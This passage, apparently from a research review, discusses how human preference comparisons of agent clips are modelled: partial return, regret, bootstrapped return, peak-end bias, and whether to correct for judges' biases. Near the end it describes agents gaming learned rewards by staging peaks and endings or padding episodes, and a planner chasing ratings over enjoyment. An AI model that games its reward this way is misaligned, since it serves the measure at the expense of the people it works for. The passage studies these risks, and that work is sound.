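Partial return predicts that both judges will tend to pick clip A, because it is shorter. If they also consider the future, the first judge will usually pick B and the second will usually pick A, although they have the same goal.

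The regret model would predict the same choices if it used each judge's beliefs, because both clips start in the same cell. But if the learner models the left edge as a dead end and assumes that the second judge knows this, it can fit that judge's preference for clip A only by assigning a high reward to the left edge. It will then send the robot there. Contrastive preference learning has the same problem, because the policy that best fits this judge's choices is one that would work well if the robot could leave on the left and reappear on the right.

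Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring clips by their bootstrapped return:

U = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(sₖ, aₖ) + V(last state)

V is the judge's estimate of future reward, which may be wrong. The learner fits two functions to the choices, r for the step rewards and V for the estimates, and trains the policy only on r. In the treasure example, the second judge's mistake goes into V, which assigns a high value to the left edge. The step rewards in r still include only the penalty for each step and the reward for the treasure. In chess, a judge may like clips in which a player captures the queen because this usually leads to a win. The captures should raise V, so the agent learns to value winning rather than captures for their own sake.

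Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation is possible under two axioms:

1. **The judge's goal is a reward function.** Their preferences between possible futures, including uncertain ones, depend only on the expected total of step rewards that each depend on the current state and action.
2. **Judgements of clips reflect that goal.** The judge imagines how each clip would continue, using a fixed idea of how the agent will act and how the environment works, and prefers the clip with the better imagined future.

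By the theorem, some pair of functions r and V then reproduces the judge's preferences between clips, and r correctly expresses the judge's goal in every such pair. The judge's picture of the future does not have to be accurate, but the second axiom also requires that, in this picture, the starting point makes no difference in the long run. This excludes a judge who imagines that a fallen robot will stay down forever while an upright one will keep walking.

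Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens when the learner assumes the wrong model. The table shows whether a learner with unlimited data and correct knowledge of the environment is sure to recover the judge's goal.

| How the judge chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | no | yes |
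| Regret, with correct beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
| Regret, with mistaken beliefs | no | no | no |
| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

Partial return is the special case of bootstrapped return in which V is zero everywhere. Bootstrapped return does not protect against mistaken beliefs if the judge follows regret, because each step's score then depends on what the judge wrongly thinks the agent should have done. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a term for the first state, which would let the model cover the version of regret that Knox and colleagues tested. The delivery data somewhat support this, since subjects gave the first state about half the weight that regret requires, and bootstrapped return gives it none.

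Marklund and Van Roy's experiments used only simulated judges. In a five-by-five grid, two judges had the same goal but different beliefs about whether the robot could pass through walls. The method recovered nearly the same reward function from both, but it took about 15,000 comparisons per judge to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the range of the rewards. A study the size of the delivery study, with 50 people answering 50 questions each, would provide only 2,500 comparisons in total. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the judge's estimates of the future then cancelled out.

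*SP3O* describes its preference model as lying between partial return and regret. The model adds an estimate of future reward to the rewards in the clip, as Marklund and Van Roy do, but its estimate assumes that the agent will keep behaving as it does in the clip. The judge therefore needs some idea of how that agent behaves, but does not have to know the best policy.

This can change the strength of a preference. Suppose the agent in the earlier example is clumsy and takes three steps for every one step of progress. If it ends the clip three steps from the goal, it will need nine more steps, and if it ends seven away, it will need 21. The clips then differ by 12 points, instead of 4 under regret, so the judge should almost never pick the second clip.

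*SP3O* allows for errors in these estimates and analyses how they affect the best clip length. When a clip is short, most of the reward comes after it ends, so the judge's choice depends heavily on a guess about that later reward. Longer clips reduce this problem, but the judge can compare fewer of them in the same time. In a simulated running task, the best length increased with the amount of footage the judge could watch, as the analysis predicted.

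In the robot experiments, a program simulated the human judges. It gave 50 separate answers for each pair of clips, which the algorithm used to estimate how far apart the clips' scores were. The program based its answers on the rewards that the agent actually went on to collect, so the experiments do not show whether people can predict an agent's future performance, or whether they take it into account.

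### Why this is not evidence for non-additive utility

Negative regret is an additive utility because it is an equally weighted sum of advantages, each of which depends only on the current state and action. In the example with the goal five steps away, a network could give each step towards the goal a score of 0 and each step away a score of −2. The totals would be 0 and −4, as the regret model predicts. The 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues could learn these scores without any change to its formula or network.

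The sum that failed in the delivery experiment was therefore the total of the rewards the subjects had been taught. A deep network can instead learn whatever step scores best fit the choices. Marklund and Van Roy point to signs that this happens in practice. Christiano and colleagues found that the rewards they fitted reflected rewards the judge expected later.

An agent can often do well with such scores. If the judge follows regret and understands the environment, a learner that assumes partial return will mistake advantages for rewards, but Marklund and Van Roy show that the same policies are optimal under both. This guarantee applies only to the environment in which the judge made the choices. If a shortcut to the goal later opens, a reward of −1 per step still leads the agent to take it, but the old advantages may penalise steps towards the shortcut because those steps used to lead away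 from the goal.

Bootstrapped return adds the value of a clip's last state to the sum of the rewards within the clip. Changing the last moment can therefore matter more than making the same change earlier, because it can also change the state from which future rewards are estimated. The rewards within the clip are still additive. The theorem cannot show that people's goals are additive, because its first axiom assumes that they are.

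None of these experiments tested a rule such as the peak-end rule, so they do not rule out that people also combine moments in a non-additive way. The delivery experiment, with only three moves per clip, was poorly suited to detecting such a rule. But some of the evidence for non-additive judgement may have a simpler explanation. In Kim and colleagues' maze task, the human judge who marked down the flipped-over robot may have given the fall extra weight as the most striking moment of the clip, or may have expected that a robot on its back would not get much further.

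## Can comparisons reveal how people combine moments?

A labeller may mark down a clip of a robot flipping over because the fall was memorable or because the robot now looks unlikely to reach the goal. Both explanations predict the same choice, so collecting more comparisons of this kind cannot show which is right. Researchers have to find pairs of clips for which the explanations predict different choices. Even then, their conclusion depends on what they count as part of the state and how they think labellers make errors.

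### What counts as a moment

Any utility can be written as a sum of step rewards if the state includes the whole history. Each step's reward is then the change in the judge's evaluation, as in the hidden-state version of the peak-end rule. Researchers can therefore refute the claim that people add up rewards only after specifying what the state contains. For example, the judge in the key-and-treasure task is non-additive only if the state leaves out the key.

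Marklund and Van Roy use this freedom to defend their own theory. A judge who simply adds up a clip's rewards can violate their axiom that people judge a clip by the future they imagine for it. To fix this, Marklund and Van Roy add an imaginary state that never earns any reward, and suppose that the judge pictures every clip continuing there. The judge's choices between real clips stay the same but now satisfy the axiom.

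Once the definition of the state is fixed, comparisons can contradict additivity. Suppose the state is the agent's position, and people compare clips in which the agent does or does not visit the key zone before the treasure zone. If utility is additive, the key visit adds the same amount whether or not the agent goes on to the treasure. Suppose people prefer the clip with the key visit 95% of the time when both clips go on to the treasure, but only 50% of the time when neither does. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the key visit adds about three points of utility when the treasure follows and none when it doesn't, so no additive utility over positions fits.

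This conclusion depends on the formula. A judge who takes the square root of the total always favours the clip with the higher total, but one extra point wins 73% of the time when the rest of each clip is worth nothing and 54% of the time when it is worth nine. A reversal is stronger evidence, because no increasing function of the total can explain why adding the same moment to both clips would change which one most people choose. Loewenstein and Prelec's lobster dinner fell just short of causing a reversal, turning a clear preference for the later French dinner into an even split.

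In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what unlimited comparisons reveal about the step rewards if the judge does add them up. If the judge's errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula and researchers can ask the judge to compare any two clips, including single steps and an empty clip, the answers determine the reward of every possible step. If the judge never makes errors, however, the answers leave the sizes of the rewards almost entirely undetermined in some environments.

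Skalse and colleagues warn that these results depend heavily on the exact form of the errors, and that real judges are unlikely to match the assumed model perfectly. The theorems describe what researchers can learn about rewards if they assume that people add them up, so they don't test that assumption.

Comparisons of whole trajectories reveal less than comparisons of clips. Suppose we assign every state a number, equal for all starting states and zero for final ones, and add the change in that number to each step's reward. Without discounting, the changes over a whole trajectory add up to minus the starting number, so every total shifts by the same amount and no choice changes. If the number is the state's value and nothing is random, the new rewards are advantages.

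*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this overlap. Its simulated judges compare whole trajectories so that the dispute between partial return and regret, which is not the paper's subject, does not affect the study. A study of how people judge needs clips on which the two models disagree.

### What a spike in a learned weight shows

Many combinations of weights and rewards give a clip the same score, so the Preference Transformer's importance weights don't necessarily show what the labeller noticed, even though Kim and colleagues saw them spike at events such as turns and falls. For example, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 on rewards of 2 and 4 give a score of 3, which means both moments matter equally and the later one is better. Weights of 0.25 and 0.75 on rewards of 4 and 8/3 also give 3, but here the later moment matters three times as much and is the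 worse of the two.

Fitting many clips narrows the possible solutions, because the network has to use the same parameters for all of them. The network's design and random starting point, not the labeller, determine which of the remaining solutions it reaches. A spike shows that the moment helped the network predict choices, but it does not by itself measure attention.

Two checks would help researchers interpret the weights. They could fit several networks from different starting points to the same labels and see whether the spikes stay in the same places. They could also fit the model to a scripted teacher that weighs every step equally. If the weights still spike at turns and falls, the spikes come from the network or the task.

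The weights in some later methods cannot measure a judge's attention, because Verma and Metcalf take theirs from a world model and Gao and colleagues take theirs from an expert's demonstration. Gao and colleagues note that their weighted sum agrees with Kahneman's view that people focus on a few salient moments. That agreement may be a reason to try unequal weights, but it does not show which moments the judge focused on.

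Measuring how much weight a person gives each moment requires moments whose value is already known. Knox and colleagues taught people the rewards in the delivery experiment, so people in a similar study could compare a clip worth 2 and then 4 with steady clips of different values. A person who weights the two moments equally would be indifferent when the steady clip is worth 3 per step. A person who gives the last moment three-quarters of the weight would be indifferent at 3.5.

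*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes an experiment of this type with consumer products. Each participant made 96 choices between pairs of fictitious products, each with four features scored from 0 to 5. The screen also showed how much each feature should count. The researchers' leading theory was a weighted sum in which high scores bring diminishing returns, and they chose pairs for which it and a rival theory predicted opposite choices. They registered the pairs and the analysis before collecting data. The same design would work for moments in a clip, although reading four numbers at once is easier than watching events unfold.

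### Comparisons that would separate the accounts

Extra weight on a clip's ending is especially hard to interpret. Suppose a walking robot scores 3, 2 and 1 in one clip as it slows down, and 1, 2 and 3 in another as it speeds up. Both clips total 6. A judge who remembers the last moment best might count it twice, giving 7 and 9. A judge who weights every moment equally, but expects the robot to continue at its final speed for one more step, also gets 7 and 9. Both judges pick the second clip 88% of the time.

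The ending can also matter more when neither memory nor foresight is involved. For example, the short-sighted scripted teacher, which *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) also uses, follows a formula that gives the ending more weight.

The table shows which clip ranks higher under each account in four comparisons. "Memory" stands for the average of the peak and the ending, and "foresight" for the sum plus expected future reward.

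| Comparison | Plain sum | Memory | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 or 1, 2, 3, and the task continues | tie | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 or 1, 2, 3, and the task is over | tie | 1, 2, 3 | tie |
| Three steps of 2 or six steps of 2, and the task is over | six steps | tie | six steps |
| 3, 2, 1 or 1, 2, 3, with free replay, and the task is over | tie | weaker preference for 1, 2, 3 | tie |

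Psychologists have compared the same painful moments in different orders, and people preferred the sequences that improved. No one seems to have run an equivalent test with clips of agents. *Designing nudge agents that promote human altruism* (2021) comes fairly close. People watched a video of robots with either a positive or a negative peak and ending, then said how much of an imaginary 1,000 yen they would give one of the robots. The averages were 512 yen after the positive version and 409 after the negative one. The difference was statistically significant but explained only about 3% of the variation in gifts. The experiment measured generosity rather than judgements of performance, and it tests the effect of order only if the two videos were otherwise equally good.

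If both clips end in a final state, nothing can follow them, so expectations about the future can't explain any remaining preference for the better ending. The delivery studies included some clips that reached a final state, but to fix the level of the rewards rather than to test this. In 72 of the 500 pairs that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used in two of their experiments, only one clip ended the task early, so the two clips had different futures.

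Two clips can also end in the same state, which makes their expected futures equal. Suppose two routes share a start and an end, and one loses 2, 1 and 1 points while the other loses 1, 1 and 2. The totals, the regrets and the remaining journeys are identical, so only a judge who cares about order would prefer the route that starts with the 2-point loss. Marklund and Van Roy tested pairs with a shared last state, but only with simulated judges. Such pairs sped up reward learning, and the benefit grew when the judge gave more weight to the future.

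Ariely and Loewenstein's experiment with annoying sounds is the nearest test of how people compare clips of unequal length. Duration mattered more when people chose between two sounds than when they rated one. In the delivery studies, some clips were shorter only because the van had reached its destination or hit a sheep, so the effect of length is mixed up with the effect of the outcome.

Comparing labellers who see each clip once with labellers who can replay it would help to separate forgetting from a deliberate judgement that endings matter. A labeller who forgot the beginning may change their mind after a second viewing, but one who cares whether the mug is upright when the robot lets go has no reason to. Bewley and Lecue let everyone replay the clips, so they had no single-viewing group for comparison.

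### Changing the answer by changing the question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether they could make people's choices follow a particular preference model. They used the delivery task and taught everyone its rewards, so they were trying to change how people used the rewards rather than what people wanted. In each experiment, they nudged one group towards partial return and another towards regret, and gave a control group no nudge.

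In the first experiment, one group saw each clip's score next to the clip. Another group saw the best score possible from the start, the best score still possible after the moves in the clip, and the difference between them, which is the regret. Nobody told participants to use these numbers.

In the second experiment, people learned to calculate either the score so far or the best possible final score, then practised choosing by that score and got feedback. In a follow-up, people received the same training with the delivery van but then answered questions about a spaceship task with different rewards.

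In the last experiment, only the question differed between groups. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows how often people chose the clip that the target model ranks higher, first in the control group and then in the group that received the nudge.

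| Method | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 39 to 43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a new task | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Showing the numbers and training people for the same task had statistically significant effects for both models. In the new task, training in partial return still worked, but training in regret made no difference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because regret is harder to calculate. People trained in regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at an average of 2.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.2 for those trained in partial return. Training in regret also had less room to improve agreement, since the control group already agreed with regret 73% of the time.

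Changing the question had a significant effect only for partial return. In a version of the task with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, the question about decision-making again did not significantly increase agreement with regret. The researchers also tried a new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", to favour the change in expected return. It did not significantly affect agreement with that model, but it significantly increased agreement with regret.

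The model that best fits a set of labels therefore depends partly on how researchers ask for them. In the training experiment, the regret model predicted choices less well for people trained in partial return than for the control group. A researcher with only one of these datasets could reach a different conclusion about how people judge, depending on which one it was.

Whichever question people answered, however, their choices still seemed to depend on whether the van's position had improved. People trained in partial return also agreed less often with the rule they had learned, that the clip with the higher score so far is better. Their average rating was 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 among people trained in regret, who rated their own rule. This supports the earlier finding that people tend to look ahead in this task.

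The size of these effects is uncertain. Apart from the first experiment, each group had only nine or ten people, and the statistical tests treated each answer as a separate observation although each person gave about 50. The researchers also excluded many people for misunderstanding the task or not paying attention, including 33 of 60 in the question experiment. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people in the control group but only 1 of 11 in the regret group, so the groups may have differed in more than their training. Trained participants also answered a question that named the quantity they had learned, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", so the effect of training includes the effect of the wording.

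The labels from people trained in partial return followed that model closely but often led to bad policies, because few of the randomly chosen clips ended early enough to determine the level of the rewards. Adding 50 artificial comparisons with early endings improved the results.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test a peak-end model, but researchers could use their method to do so. They could show two groups the same pairs of clips, then ask one group which clip was better overall and the other which had the better average moment. If the ending's influence disappeared when the question changed, it would look more like a habit of answering than a fixed part of what people want.

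### When people step in

Corrections show when a person decided to intervene, which a choice between finished clips does not. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. The participants could stop the arm at any point and show it a better movement.

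Wang and Fitzgerald compared two accounts of how a person perceives the robot's behaviour before intervening. In the **steady-decline** account, its perceived value falls at every step until the person intervenes. In the **peak-and-drop** account, inspired by the peak-end rule, the value rises to a peak and then falls. Nobody observes the peak, so the method alternates between estimating where it is and refitting the value function.

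Each account turns the movement before a correction into many small comparisons. Under steady decline, for example, every step is better than the next. A neural network assigns each step a value based on features such as progress towards the goal and how closely the movement matches what a person would expect.

The researchers could not check these values directly, so they used them to infer where the robot was supposed to put the object and to predict how many seconds remained before the person would step in. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

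| Account | Error in inferring the goal | Error in predicting the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 0.159 | 0.94 seconds |
| Peak and drop | 0.239 | 1.11 seconds |

The goal error is the KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from a target centred on the true goal. Steady decline outperformed the other account on both measures. It also did so when the researchers compared every pair of moments before the correction instead of only neighbouring ones, although both accounts then did worse.

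The order of the values also mattered, since errors increased for both accounts when the researchers shuffled the values before making the time predictions. This tested the learned values, so it does not show how people would judge a video with its moments rearranged.

The result is evidence against peak-and-drop, but it provides little evidence for or against the peak-end rule. The peak-end rule describes how people combine moments into a judgment of a finished episode, while peak-and-drop describes how the value of the moments themselves changes during an episode that is going wrong. A person could watch a robot get steadily worse and still remember mainly its worst moment and the end.

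The comparison may also have put peak-and-drop at a disadvantage. The method allowed a peak only after the first fifth of the time before the correction, which built in an initial rise even if the robot went wrong from the start. The network's values came from training it to identify the true goal, and nobody rated how good the robot looked at each moment. The scores therefore show which account is more useful for these two tasks, but not what values people perceived.

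### One crowd or several kinds of judge

Most of these analyses pool the answers of many people, which can produce a rule that nobody follows. In the earlier example, with scores of 2, 2, 2 for clip A and 0, 0, 5 for clip B, a judge who adds up the scores picks A 73% of the time, while a judge who follows the peak-end rule picks it 5% of the time. If the labellers are split evenly between the two rules, A wins 39% of the comparisons. A single model fitted to this pair would imply a mild preference for B, which no labeller has.

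According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the two main ways to handle such differences are to model each labeller separately and to model the group's average preference. Some researchers instead assume that labellers share the same utilities and differ only in how consistently they choose. That assumption would not help here, because lower consistency could bring the 73% closer to 50% but could not turn it into 5%.

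Labels from real crowds may contain several distinct patterns of preference. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) suggests this as an explanation for the poor results it reports when methods designed for a single judge learned from crowd labels. It did not test this explanation, and careless answers could have a similar effect.

The corrections study suggests the opposite. For both steady decline and peak-and-drop, performance was about the same for people whose corrections were left out of the network's training as for people whose corrections were included. People may therefore step in at similar moments, at least when they all supervise the same robot on a simple task.

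To find out whether people combine moments differently, researchers need several people to each judge many of the same informative pairs. In the training and question experiments, each person judged 50 pairs, but no two people in a group saw the same ones, apart from a final attention check, so an unusual set of answers could be due to either the person or the pairs. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) asks several people about each pair, and argues that keeping track of their differences can reveal minority groups that a pooled label would hide. Its purpose is to train agents, but similar data on clips that differ only in the order of their moments could show whether some people add up what they see while others judge by the ending.

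## Should an agent learn the judge's biases along with the judge's goals?

If some people judge an episode mainly by its peak and its ending, a model fitted to their labels will reproduce that bias, and someone has to decide whether the agent should cater to it. Early and colleagues raise this question about an imagined holiday planner that learns from customers' star ratings. The planner could use the bias to earn higher ratings, or correct for it and plan the holiday that customers would enjoy most from day to day. Early and colleagues leave the choice to people with more relevant expertise.

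### Two holiday planners

Imagine a customer who enjoys each day independently of the others, on a scale from 0 to 10, but rates the whole holiday by the average of the best day and the last. The same budget pays for either of two plans:

| Plan | Enjoyment each day | Total enjoyment | Customer's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 35 | 7 |
| Showpiece | 4, 4, 10, 4, 9 | 31 | 9.5 |

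A planner trained on the ratings would choose the showpiece plan, which saves on hotels to pay for a balloon flight on the third day and a grand dinner on the last. A planner that removed the bias would choose the even plan, which the customer would enjoy more but rate lower.

The second planner cannot remove the bias just by deleting the model's memory. If the hidden-state model rewards each day by the change in the customer's verdict, the days of the showpiece plan earn 4, 0, 6, −3 and 2.5. The fourth day gets a penalty, although the customer enjoyed it as much as the first. To recover the daily enjoyment, the designer must know the rule that turns days into ratings. Under the peak-end rule, if two holidays differ only in their last day, and that day is not the best of either holiday, a one-point gap in the ratings means a two-point gap in enjoyment of the last day. But an activity that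 is never the best or the last part of anyone's holiday does not affect the ratings, so no correction can recover its value.

Early and colleagues argue that the reward model should include the judge's bias whether or not the designer wants the planner to share it. A plain sum fitted to these ratings would suit neither kind of planner, because it would attribute the effects of timing to the activities themselves.

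### What a corrected judgement would measure

Economists and psychologists have argued about a similar choice for much longer. In *Back to Bentham*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguish two meanings of "utility". **Decision utility** is the weight an outcome carries in a person's choices. **Experienced utility** is how good or bad the outcome feels. People can report it moment by moment (**instant utility**) or look back on the whole episode (**remembered utility**).

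Their example is a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. He forgets the shock by the next morning, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities. The holiday customer is a milder case. Star ratings measure remembered utility, so the first planner maximises that, while the second maximises the customer's total experienced utility.

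The case for the total rests on three axioms:

1. Adding a stretch of time that feels neither good nor bad does not change the value of an episode.
2. Making a moment better never makes the episode worse.
3. Replacing part of an episode with a better part makes the whole better, whatever comes before or after.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin prove that anyone who accepts these axioms must value an episode by converting each moment's instant utility with a function that never decreases, then adding up the results over time, so the order of the moments makes no difference. The peak-end rule breaks the third axiom, because improving the first day of the showpiece plan from 4 to 7 would leave the rating at 9.5.

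This total is not necessarily additive in the sense used for reward models. Someone who played tennis all morning may prefer an afternoon with a book to a strenuous walk, while someone who sat at a computer may prefer the walk. The theory allows for this because the instant utility of the afternoon already includes the effects of the morning. A planner that corrected for its customers' faulty memories would therefore still need to store information about their earlier activities to track how tired they were.

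The total can also include the pleasure of remembering. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin count a safari in Kenya and the later evenings of slides and stories as one outcome. If the showpiece plan gave the customer more than four extra points of enjoyment in later years, it would be the better plan even without bias.

People seem to reject duration neglect when they notice it. Most followed the peak-end rule when they judged written profiles of painful episodes one at a time, but when they had to choose between a longer and a shorter episode, they almost always chose the one with less pain. In a study with unpleasant sounds, however, people tended to prefer ten seconds of loud noise followed by four seconds of quieter noise to the same ten seconds alone, and experience over a series of ten decisions did not change this.

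A defender of the judge can reply that some preferences about the shape of an episode survive reflection. A person may want a holiday, a career or a piece of music to build towards its end, and may still want this after seeing how the moments add up. The axioms rule that preference out from the start, except where the order of events changes how the moments feel. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin apply their theory only where a separate value judgement has made experience the standard, and they do not claim that pleasure and pain are all that matters. They also say they are not arguing for paternalism. They think freedom and the danger that power will be abused are better reasons to respect people's choices than the assumption that people know what is good for them.

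People's quick labels do not necessarily deserve the same respect as their considered judgements. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often have no settled opinion and form one on the spot. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from two datasets used for language models, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Asking people to predict their own enjoyment also has problems, because they underestimate how well they will adapt to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about (Kahneman and Sugden, 2005).

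For many robot tasks, experienced utility provides no standard. When a robot arm carries a mug across a table, for example, nobody feels anything at each step. A designer who wants to correct the labels needs another standard, such as whether the mug arrived unbroken, and a judge who gives extra weight to the ending may already be applying it.

### Telling a bias from a goal

A designer who has decided to remove biases must first identify them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat behaviour as the result of a reward function and a "planner", the process that turns a person's goals into actions, including all their biases. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour if the planner is unrestricted. For example, someone who always turns left may like what is on the left, or may want to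 go right and always turn the wrong way.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not help, because some of the simplest are ones nobody would accept. In one, the person has no goals and follows a fixed rule. In another, which is about as simple as the sensible explanation, the person wants the exact opposite of what they seem to want and plans in exactly the wrong way. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions", which it cannot get from observation alone. Without them, whatever the agent does, some goal consistent with the person's behaviour would make the agent's loss at least half the largest possible.

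The theorem is about observed policies, but the same ambiguity arises with comparisons. If we reverse the sign of every utility and assume that the judge tends to pick the clip with the lower utility, every predicted probability stays the same. More realistically, a customer who forgets the middle of a holiday would give the showpiece plan the same 9.5 as one who actually wants a highlight and a grand finale. Bootstrapped return separates goals from mistaken beliefs only by assuming that the judge's goal is a sum of step rewards.

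*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) looks for the weakest assumptions that would be enough. It describes a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A system that wrongly attributed this to a preference for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so the student could write it again.

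The method trains a neural network to imitate how the person plans, including their biases, and then uses it to infer the person's goals from their behaviour. It assumes that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. It also needs either some tasks where the goal is already known or an assumption that the person is close to optimal. In simulations, learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the gain from learning the bias.

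A judge's goals are easier to find out in some settings than in others. A travel company could ask some customers to record their enjoyment every evening, fit a rule relating these records to their later star ratings, and use it to correct other customers' ratings. This would work only if the other customers combined their daily enjoyment into a rating in the same way. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin suggest the more direct approach of asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how good it was on average, then calculating the total.

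Sometimes the missing assumption comes from an answer key. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, trained language models on questions designed to trigger biases such as the gambler's fallacy. In their simulated labels, the biased answer usually beat the correct one three times out of four. Another language model estimated the probability D that bias had influenced each choice, and the method set the precision coefficient in the Bradley-Terry formula to

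β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the threshold for suspicion and k controls how sharply β falls around it. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, a choice with a D of 0.1 gets a coefficient of 0.98, and one with a D of 0.9 gets 0.02, so it has almost no effect on the fitted rewards. The resulting models chose biased answers less often and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

This method discards suspect labels and relies on the rest. It would be less useful with a judge who applies the peak-end rule to every clip, because few unbiased labels might remain. Horter and colleagues also used known answers to tune k and θ, and a few annotated examples of each bias to correct the detector. There is no known answer for how much an early stumble should count relative to a late one.

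### When the model of the judge is wrong

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases, including an "extremal" person who tries to maximise the highest reward along a trajectory instead of the sum. A learner watched these people act and inferred their rewards. When it assumed that a biased person was pursuing the sum with random errors, its conclusions could be less accurate than its initial guess. In many cases, it did much better if it knew the type of bias, even if it was wrong about the strength.

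Biased people could also reveal more about their goals than perfectly rational ones, if the learner has the right model of them. In a driving simulation, far-sighted drivers merged into traffic in much the same way whatever speed they preferred, but short-sighted drivers who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake, which made their preference obvious.

A simpler remedy is to keep the standard model and assume that the person makes more random errors. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tried this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, with a simulated extremal person among others. Fitting the precision coefficient to the person's behaviour gave better inferences than leaving it at 1, but often much worse ones than knowing the actual bias. A lower coefficient makes a wrong prediction less confident but cannot reverse it, so the learner gives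 the person's choices less weight without correcting for the bias.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that an arbitrarily small error in the model of the judge can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. Their example is contrived, because it places the judge's biases at exactly the actions that the learner observes. They also prove that, under a smoothness condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average error in the model. The condition roughly requires that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Many natural biases, though not all, satisfy this condition.

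A learner can also be misled if it is wrong about what a person was able to judge. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who cannot evaluate the cheaper of two packages on its merits. A robot that doesn't realise this will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, this kind of mistake pushes the learner towards the opposite of the true reward.

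Most of this evidence comes from simulated people who demonstrate a task rather than compare clips. Ghosal and colleagues tested seven real people, whose comparisons were close to optimal, so fitting the coefficient made little difference to what the learner inferred.

### Staged peaks and padded episodes

An agent that maximises a utility will look for the easiest way to raise it. *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (Veselý, Todorov and colleagues, 2026) compares two ten-step paths. The steady path earns 2 at every step, for a total of 20. The peaked path earns 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and nothing at the others, for a total of 16. Under the peak-end rule, however, the peaked path scores 8 and the steady path 2. We could therefore expect an agent trained on a peak-and-end utility to produce one high reward and a good finish, and neglect the other steps.

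It is unclear how far the agent could take this neglect. A bad enough accident might itself become the most intense moment and ruin the rating. None of the experiments that Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin review mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments, so they don't show how people would weigh a triumph against an accident.

An agent trained on a sum has the opposite incentive. Suppose it could extend the peaked path by 100 steps worth 0.5 each. It would do so because the total would rise from 16 to 66, but a peak-end judge's rating would fall from 8 to 5.25. If the judge valued the total, the extra steps would be an improvement, provided 0.5 really was better than nothing. The axioms for total utility rely on a natural zero, the point at which a moment is neither good nor bad. Comparisons of equally long clips do not reveal that point, so an agent could learn a small positive reward for slightly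 tedious behaviour and prolong it.

Both are predictions. Early and colleagues expect the holiday planner to spend its time and budget on the key moments, but they did not test this, and no one seems to have trained an agent on a peak-end utility learned from people. The first strategy can work on patients. In the colonoscopy trial, a longer procedure with a milder ending left them with better memories. The doctors had a good reason to try it, since they hoped patients would be more willing to return for another examination. The nearest evidence for the second strategy is the delivery experiment, in which the additive model produced a policy worse than random when the data contained no clips that ended early.

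New labels may correct an agent that drags episodes out more easily than one that stages peaks and endings. Judges who watch whole episodes can mark down the dragging. But a judge who rates episodes by their peaks and endings will approve of staged ones, so each new round of labels will reinforce the agent's strategy.

An agent may also favour peaks without learning this from anyone. Veselý and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate the value of each path from its ordinary discounted rewards, with no human judge. The correct values were 16.05 for the steady path and 12.81 for the peaked one, but the network rated the peaked path higher when its learning method passed an intermediate amount of credit for later rewards back to earlier steps. The network changed its parameters in proportion to its error, so the large error from a single surprising reward could outweigh many small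 corrections.

The bias disappeared when the researchers used RMSprop, a training method that scales down unusually large updates. They suggest that the peak-end rule in people may have a similar origin, but an experiment with two paths and a network of 16 hidden units is weak evidence for this, and it did not test the effect of the ending separately. Still, when an agent seeks out peaks, the result gives designers a reason to check the learning algorithm before they blame the labels.
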